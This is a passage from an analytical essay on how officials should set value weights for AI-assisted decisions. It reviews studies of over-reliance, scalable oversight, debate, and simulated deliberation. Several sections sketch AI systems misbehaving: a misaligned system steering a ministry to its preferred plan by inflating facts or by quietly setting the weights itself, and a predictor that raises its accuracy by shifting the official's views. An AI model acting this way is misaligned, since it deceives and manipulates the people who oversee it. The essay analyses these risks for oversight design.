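Jain and colleagues compared nine versions of the assistant with no help, using different people for each. Only the version that showed just search results and selected quotations significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. When the AI system's own verdict was correct, this version raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people were about as accurate with this version (64.0%) as without help (61.5%).

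When people saw the AI system's verdict as well as its evidence and reasoning, they were right about 86% of the time if it was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted people if it was wrong. They over-relied on the AI system, meaning they followed its advice even when it was wrong. People who saw the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also over-relied on it. Showing the verdict alone produced no statistically significant over-reliance. Showing two opposing AI arguments avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the AI system was right, perhaps because there was so much text that people ignored it.

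The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% is not all due to the evidence. Jain and colleagues opened the final evidence experiment to people who had taken part before, so many participants had practice. In a later round, practised people reached 82.7% on their own, and combining their unassisted votes with the AI verdicts gave 90.3%. Evidence no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the full output with verdicts and confidence made them do worse. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured the results on, so it might work less well on new ones.

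A more serious limit for the ministry is that the test had known answers, so the researchers could check that the AI system was usually right when its 50 runs agreed. If an AI system recommended a weight of 0.50 on lives in all 50 runs, that would show only that it is consistent. Nobody could use the agreement to decide which value questions to send to people.

Over-reliance is also harder to detect in value judgments than in factual ones. Suppose an official's weight on lives falls from 0.60 to 0.52 after an AI system recommends 0.50. She may have learned something from the system's reasons or simply deferred to it, and there is no correct weight to compare hers with. Researchers would have to check whether she gives the same weight a month later, under a different elicitation method and after hearing the opposing arguments.

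### Looking harder and trusting more

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reached a less hopeful conclusion about simple forms of scalable oversight. They began with a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who questioned a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On general-knowledge questions, correct answers came from shorter conversations, with an average of 4.5 messages from the person compared with 5.6 for wrong answers, which suggests that questioning the model at length was not what helped. A repeat of the experiment showed the same pattern, though a reading-comprehension task did not. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people often answered from their own knowledge when they could and accepted the model's answer when they couldn't, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

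Their first new experiment used questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, which few people could answer unaided. Each of 192 participants answered four questions, then talked to a language model and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% the model achieved alone. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference overall, but these participants moved less towards the model's answer and did better when it was wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating.

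In the second experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 such questions over several weeks. They gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the listed points were likely to be useful.

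Most worryingly, doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Participants may have trusted the whole answer more whenever they found support for any part of it. Ten other people who did the research without seeing an AI answer were right 73% of the time on average, and two of them did better than all 106 participants who saw one. Ten people are too few to show that the AI answers were useless, but their results raise that possibility.

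Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods and questions with two possible answers, so more elaborate forms of oversight could do better. Their results still matter for officials who reflect on recommended weights. An official who knows the AI system favours plan B might spend a week collecting reasons to care about privacy and feel she had checked the recommendation carefully.

### Designing the help

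The official should give her own answer before she sees the AI system's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. But the freelancers in the second experiment also answered first and still became more confident in wrong answers, so answering first is not enough by itself. It also leaves a record of her original weights, without which nobody could tell how much the system's help had changed them.

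The AI system should normally give the official information to help her judge, without recommending a weight or showing a confidence score. For value judgements, that information might include patients' accounts of living with a condition, the price per averted death that her weights imply, or the plans that a different weight would select. The fact-checking results support this rule for beginners, but showing people evidence no longer made a significant difference once they had practised. A ministry would therefore have to keep testing its assistant as its officials gain experience.

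The AI system should also let people see the consequences of a principle while they can still change it. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a tool that does this for judging AI-written answers. A person first marks or writes down a piece of information that a good answer should contain. A language model then rephrases it as a standard question and shows which existing answers would satisfy it, and the person can edit the question before accepting it. Dietz also restricts the model to tasks that people can check and doesn't let it add its own criteria. Dietz didn't run a user study, so the case for this design rests on earlier research about how people defer to machine suggestions.

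When an official wants to hear arguments, she should get the best case for both a higher and a lower weight. In one of two experiments, this seemed to help when the model was wrong, but in the other it did nothing useful. Short arguments would at least be harder to ignore. Officials could also each work with a different AI system, question order and set of sample cases. If their weights then differ in line with the help they received, the ministry will know that the help is influencing them, even without correct weights for comparison.

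Finally, the form should let the official answer "I don't know". If she accepts the AI system's answer whenever she has none, as she reasonably might in a general-knowledge quiz, the system will set the value weights on which she has no view. Instead, the system should leave those weights as ranges and calculate whether they could change the decision.

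## AI systems that supply the weights themselves

If an official leaves some weights blank, the ministry may be tempted to let an AI system fill them in, especially when a new plan with forty attributes arrives every week. The system could predict what the official would have written, simulate a discussion among citizens and use the weights they settle on, or rely on its own judgement of how much privacy matters. The ministry can check a prediction against what the official later says, and a simulation against a real discussion, but it can't check the system's own judgement this way because that judgement isn't meant to match what any person thinks.

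### Predicting a person's answer

Models can predict familiar choices fairly well. In Cash and Oppenheimer's study, they predicted 84% of people's later choices among homes. Choices in moral dilemmas are harder to predict, and hour-long interviews hardly improved GPT-5's predictions.

An AI system can also score well on a test and still make mistakes that matter. Suppose the official's true weights are the first set in the hospital example (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), but the system predicts the second set (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). If the differences between plans on each attribute are independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the two sets of weights favour the same plan in about 94% of random pairs. Yet the system would choose plan B in the hospital example, where the official would choose plan A. Most of its mistakes would involve plans that the official values almost equally, so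 they would do little harm until the differences on individual attributes become very large.

A perfect prediction would reproduce the flaws of the form the official filled in. If that form inflated the weight of privacy by splitting it into three items, the system would learn the inflated weight as hers. But a good predictor could also estimate in seconds her answers to a dozen different forms, which would take her days to fill in. The ministry could then see how much her weights depend on the form.

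A system can also become more accurate by changing the person it predicts. Suppose it recommends a weight of 0.60 on lives to an official who would have said 0.50, and each time she sees the recommendation she moves a fifth of the remaining distance towards it. After six rounds her weight is 0.574, and she prefers plan A. The system's error has shrunk from 0.10 to less than 0.03, which would look like an improvement if accuracy were the only measure. Something like this could happen in practice. Some groups that used the Habermas Machine moved in the same direction, and people in DeepMind's fact-checking experiment over-relied on AI verdicts even though those questions had correct answers. To detect this effect, the ministry would need to ask for weights from some officials who never see the predictions.

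### Simulating a deliberation

The best-known plan for simulating a public discussion is *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), which Jan Leike wrote while working on AI alignment at OpenAI. He wanted AI systems to adapt to individual users, but some decisions about their behaviour have to apply to everybody, and technology companies mostly made those decisions alone. OpenAI employees wrote the rules for what the company's models could say and often disagreed about the details. Leike worried that without a better process, commercial incentives would determine such decisions.

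Leike's model for that process is the mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision. A reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months. At $200,000 each, a million questions would cost $200 billion. Leike estimated that a dollar spent on running a language model, at the prices of the time, could simulate a deliberation that would take people dozens of hours. He wanted people to stay involved in important decisions, and proposed simulation as a cheap approximation for the many smaller ones.

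The proposal has four steps:

1. Collect questions that depend on values, such as how a chatbot should respond when someone asks about abortion. Leave out mathematics and purely factual questions.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate about these questions, and record them. AI assistants gather the information and answer factual questions. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views, because people in the same demographic group often disagree.
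3. Train a language model on the recordings to imitate each participant, given what that participant wrote.
4. For each new question, have copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, and combine their conclusions into one answer.

Leike imagined a button beside every ChatGPT answer that lets a user dispute it. Pressing it would start a simulated mini-public to discuss whether the answer was appropriate. The user could read the discussion or join it.

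The outcome depends heavily on how the system combines the simulated citizens' conclusions. Suppose five of them give lives weights of 0.62, 0.62, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. Three prefer plan A, so A wins a vote. If the system averages the weights instead, it gets 0.548 and plan B wins. Leike considers several methods, including discussion until the participants reach a compromise, and quadratic voting, which gives minorities more influence on the questions they care about most. He suggests repeating the simulation with other methods and other participants to see whether the outcome changes. Here a different method would change it, so the ministry would learn that the simulated citizens had not settled the question.

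Leike would test the whole system by asking the original participants how well the model represents them. A better test, though the most expensive, is whether simulated mini-publics reach the same decisions as real ones. He would keep making such comparisons so that the simulation stays accurate, and notes that they work only if the simulated backgrounds belong to people who could hold the real deliberation. This is a serious limit for unfamiliar outcomes, because if real citizens can't understand a plan well enough to judge it, no real mini-public can confirm what the simulated one decides. Leike also expects the model to do worse on questions unlike its training data and on very unusual views.

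Making simulated people better at deliberating without changing their values is also difficult. Hard questions require expertise, but people who learn more and think more critically tend to change their values. A simulated citizen might study consciousness for the equivalent of ten years before deciding how much a simulated hospital patient counts. Her answer might be wiser than that of the woman she represents, but the woman might not recognise it as her own.

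Leike describes the proposal as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's ideal of what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The simulation doesn't extrapolate very far. It represents people's present values, so somebody has to record new deliberations if those values change. Leike accepts that this limits moral progress to human speed. He suggests eventually replacing each simulated participant with an AI system much smarter than the person it represents but closely aligned with that person. The weights would then depend on the AI system's own judgement of what the person's values imply. People would also have to know that the system was aligned, which is what scalable oversight was supposed to help them find out.

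### The weights a model already has

Using a model's own weights requires knowing what they are, and one way to find out is to ask the model. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in *Self-Interpretability*, using two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 agents, each facing one kind of decision. An agent named Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos. The options differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height. For each agent, the researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and +100, so an agent was as likely to prefer small condos with low ceilings as large ones with high ceilings.

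The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each agent, without ever stating the weights. When the trained models then chose on the agents' behalf between new options, the weights fitted to their choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The researchers later gave them practice with examples of correct reports about other agents. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the fitted ones:

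| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from training, before practice | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights from training, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained weights, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained weights, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which had not seen the agents' choices, reported weights that correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with those the trained models used. The trained models' reports were therefore not just guesses about what most people would want. The trained models also couldn't have worked out the weights from their own choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the reports came from introspection or whether the training had also taught the models to describe themselves correctly.

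The untrained weights come from another 100 characters whose choices the models had never been shown, so these weights reflect the models' predictions about somebody else, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would like. The experiment does not show what weights either model would apply when making its own judgment of a hospital plan.

Plunkett and colleagues compare the results after practice with the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people, the highest human figure they know of. The comparison is rough because the human figure averages correlations within each person, while the models' figures pool 500 attributes from 100 kinds of decision. Knowing only whether each attribute counts for or against an option also raises the pooled correlation a lot. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, a report that gets every direction right but gives every attribute a weight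 of the same size would correlate with them at about 0.87. An official would need much more than the directions, since she already knows that deaths and costs are bad and wants to know the rate at which to trade one for the other.

The experiment also shows that a system can have coherent weights and know what they are without the weights being right. Preferences are coherent if they fit a single consistent ranking. Each invented agent was perfectly coherent because it always chose the option with the highest weighted sum. The models learned to follow these weights fairly closely and could report them with some accuracy, although the weights were randomly generated and expressed nobody's values. A system could similarly give deaths averted a weight of 0.05, apply it consistently to a thousand plans and describe it exactly. It would pass the tests of stability, agreement between methods and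 accurate self-report. If it argued well, it could also defend the weight against every objection.

Coherence can even make wrong weights more harmful. An official whose weight on lives varies around the right value will sometimes spend too much to avert a death and sometimes too little, but a system that always gives lives too little weight will make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. Accurate self-reports are more useful than coherence, because they let people notice a wrong weight and reject it. Such reports could become an important safeguard, since the researchers instilled new weights in the models with only 5,000 examples of choices.

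In existing products, an AI system's weights may be numbers its developers chose. *AI-Based Thesis Assessment* (Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues, 2026) examines RubiSCoT, which uses a language model to grade student theses on 35 criteria across five chapters. The developers had set the weights by expert judgement. When the researchers asked 84 thesis supervisors to divide 100% among the criteria in each chapter, the supervisors' weights differed from the developers' by an average of 4.3 percentage points per criterion. This is a considerable difference, since the average weight is only about 14 points. In the introduction, the developers gave academic positioning 16 points more than the supervisors did, while the supervisors put more weight on how a student framed the problem.

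The researchers then tried the supervisors' weights on 80 theses that supervisors had already graded. They measured how far the system's chapter scores deviated from the human ones, as a percentage of the human score:

| Chapter | Average difference in weights (points) | System with default weights | System with best set of supervisor weights | Two supervisors compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 6.9 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 2.5% |
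| Literature review | 6.7 | 12.0% | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| Research design | 1.7 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 5.2% |
| Results and discussion | 2.6 | 10.9% | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| Conclusion | 3.6 | 11.6% | 11.2% | 5.9% |
| All chapters | 4.3 | 11.2% | 10.9% | 4.4% |

The overall improvement could easily be due to chance. In the two chapters where the weights differed most, replacing them made almost no difference. As with Dawes's rough weights, this is less surprising if a good introduction tends to do well on every criterion. For instance, if the system scores a chapter 70 and 75 out of 100 on two criteria, moving 16 points of weight from one to the other changes the chapter's overall score by 0.8.

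Gursahaney and colleagues suspect that the system and the supervisors interpret the criteria differently. The supervisors who answered the survey may also not have been the ones who graded the theses, so their weights may not have matched the graders'. If the researchers' explanation is right, the ministry could set every weight itself and still leave much of the evaluation to the AI system. A literature review's score for "analytical synthesis" is partly a value judgement, and so is a privacy score of 0.4, unless the privacy score stands for something people can count, such as leaked records.

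### What people give up with the weights

If people set the weights, a misaligned AI system has to mislead them about the facts, which they can in principle check. Suppose the system is trying to get the ministry to build plan A, but the official holds the second set of weights, which favours plan B. To make plan A come out ahead, the system has to exaggerate its savings by at least £17 million, or claim that it averts more than 100 deaths when it averts 90. An auditor could detect the exaggerated savings by checking the suppliers' quotations, and the builders' invoices would eventually expose them.

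If the system also supplies the weights, it can report every fact truthfully and still make Plan A win by raising the weight on lives from 0.50 to 0.58. Nobody can check the 0.58 against an invoice. Even an honest system could set the weight wrong without anyone being able to prove it.

The power gained by controlling the weights depends on the options. In the Denver dispute, only three of the 80 bullets could have the highest weighted sum of stopping power and safety, whatever the weights. A system that controlled the weights but had to report the facts truthfully could therefore have picked any of those three, while one that could also falsify the facts could have picked any of the 80. When options are compared on more attributes, fewer of them dominate one another, so control over the weights usually gives a system more plans to choose from.

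Human control of the weights is an imperfect safeguard. A system can steer an official with true descriptions or a biased shortlist, and some facts are too hard for people to check. But the safeguard makes deception harder, and if the official writes down her weights before the plans arrive, anyone can later see whether the chosen plan followed from them. The ministry could also require an AI system to record its weights in advance. That would stop the system from tailoring them to the plans on the shortlist, unless it had also designed the plans.

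### Human errors in unknown places

People's judgements contain mistakes too, so oversight methods that depend on them need some assumption about how many. In a post for UK AISI, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes one for debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. He assumes that people answer wrongly on at most a small fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. People may also make errors in known places, which he leaves to other methods.

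In the proposed debate, an AI system called Alice argues that a statement is true, and another called Bob tries to refute her. Bob may replace some of the human answers Alice relies on with any answers he likes, for at most a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters are powerful enough, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up no matter which answers within that limit are wrong.

Suppose Alice argues for plan B and Bob argues against it. Plan A averts 30 more deaths, but people have judged plan B's lower cost to be worth averting 24 deaths and its better privacy to be worth averting 16. Together these come to 40, so plan B wins. If Bob can have either judgement struck out, plan A wins. If plan A averted only 15 more deaths, plan B would still win with either judgement struck out.

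Bob's list of answers to overrule would be too long to write down, so the post suggests using a saved copy of Bob, which the debaters can ask about one question at a time. Testing the copy on random questions shows whether it overrules too many answers.

The post acknowledges a problem with the choice of question distribution. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters steer them towards very different ones. If those questions mostly fall within the other 1%, people could be wrong about nearly every question in the debate. Researchers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly. For value weights, the unfamiliar questions are about outcomes nobody has experienced.

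Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε, since many of the questions have no correct answers to compare people's answers with. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would provide some evidence about ε if researchers know the distribution. Another was to raise ε until the method can no longer make progress on the task, then lower it a little. The reply called this option not amazing. Researchers would learn how many errors they can guard against while still making progress, but not how many errors people actually make.

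Dai also doubted that many arguments could survive Bob's objections. He imagined replacing the human judge with a perfect source of answers about whether computer programs ever stop running. In a debate about one program, Bob could overrule every relevant answer, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs. This assumes that Bob can choose what to overrule after hearing the question, and Dai was not sure that he can. If Bob can, the problem is just as bad for value judgements, because the judgements relevant to any one hospital are a tiny fraction of all the judgements people could make.

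Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* describes a way to test evaluators on real tasks without knowing the right answers. Researchers alter an answer in a way that clearly makes it worse, then run a randomised trial to see whether AI assistance helps people tell the altered version from the original.

The ministry could apply this to weights by making a plan slightly worse on privacy and no better on anything else. If the official rates the altered plan as highly as the original, she has made an error under any weights that value privacy. But this tests only whether she notices the change and counts it as a loss. To test whether she trades privacy for lives at the right rate, the researchers would need a trade they already know is bad, and knowing that requires the correct weights.

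AI-supplied weights don't avoid the problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that AI agents' work will contain undetected systematic errors when a task lacks clear criteria and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. A model that learns weights from human answers would inherit the errors people share. A model that relies on its own judgement might avoid some of those errors, but people would know even less about where it goes wrong than about where they go wrong themselves.

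A more cautious AI system would report when a question lies outside the range where people's answers have proved dependable, and would then leave the weight open. This may be more realistic than finding the right weight, because researchers know much more about where human judgement has been tested than about which judgements would be right elsewhere. But it would limit what people could use the system for, and a less scrupulous competitor might not accept that limit.

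### The democratic objection

Even if an AI system could predict perfectly how citizens would vote on hospital weights, many people would still want to hold the vote. In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali judge uses of language models in democracy by six values that democratic institutions serve, some of which don't depend on the quality of the decisions. They argue that language models cannot serve some democratic functions even in principle. They would keep the models well away from formal democratic decisions, but see good uses for them in the informal public sphere, where people find information and discuss politics.

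In a post on AI and values, Google DeepMind (2020) favoured voting and broad-based deliberation for similar reasons, saying that they reflect the value of equality and could give the principles behind AI systems widespread legitimacy. The predicted vote has both advantages to a lesser degree. In a real vote, even a citizen who loses had the same chance as everyone else to influence the result. In a predicted vote, she influences it only as far as the model represents her correctly, and she can't withdraw her support by changing her mind on the day of the vote.

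Connor, a researcher at Leiden University, makes a related criticism of Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's statements, and of its experiments with language models. Connor argues that the developers treat consensus as a pattern for a computer to find instead of something people achieve by talking to each other. According to Connor, this produces "illusions of consensus" and separates public opinion from the individuals who supposedly hold it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that real mini-publics, in which randomly chosen people deliberate, cover only one aspect of a healthy democracy, so even a perfect simulation of one would leave the others out.

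Leike lists several of these drawbacks himself. Most people never take part in the simulation, which relies on technology they don't understand. If a decision turns out badly, engineers can read the discussion and adjust the system, but there is no person who made the decision and can answer for it. He also considers it a warning sign that he is proposing technology to solve a social problem that technology created.

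Defenders of AI-supplied weights can reply that weights people set without AI also reflect errors and outside influence. An official's answer depends partly on the form she fills in, which nobody voted on either. For the millions of small questions that Leike has in mind, the realistic alternative to a simulation may be a number that a developer chose.

The values written for an AI system can depend greatly on who chooses them. In 2023, members of the public used Polis to propose and vote on principles for an AI system, and Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* turned the results into a constitution. Its values overlapped by only about 50% with those in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. This figure compares the documents, and models trained on them might behave more alike, but it is still a reason to doubt that a developer's defaults express what the public would choose.

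The reply is strong against the view that human weights are more accurate, but much weaker against the claim that people are entitled to decide. A minister who sets a bad weight can explain herself in parliament, listen to her critics and lose the next election, and her successor can change the weight. Mistakes by many officials may also partly cancel out, while one widely used AI system would repeat its mistakes everywhere. An AI-supplied weight may be an acceptable substitute in a small, reversible decision that anyone can appeal, but it is a poor one when the weights determine how a whole health service treats its patients.

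The right of appeal could miss some mistakes. In Leike's example of the disputed ChatGPT answer, the case can go to a human reviewer if the simulated mini-public disagrees with the answer. But if the same underlying model wrote the answer and plays the citizens, the simulated citizens may make the same mistake and approve the answer, and no reviewer would see the case. To catch such mistakes, people would also need to review a random sample of the approved answers.
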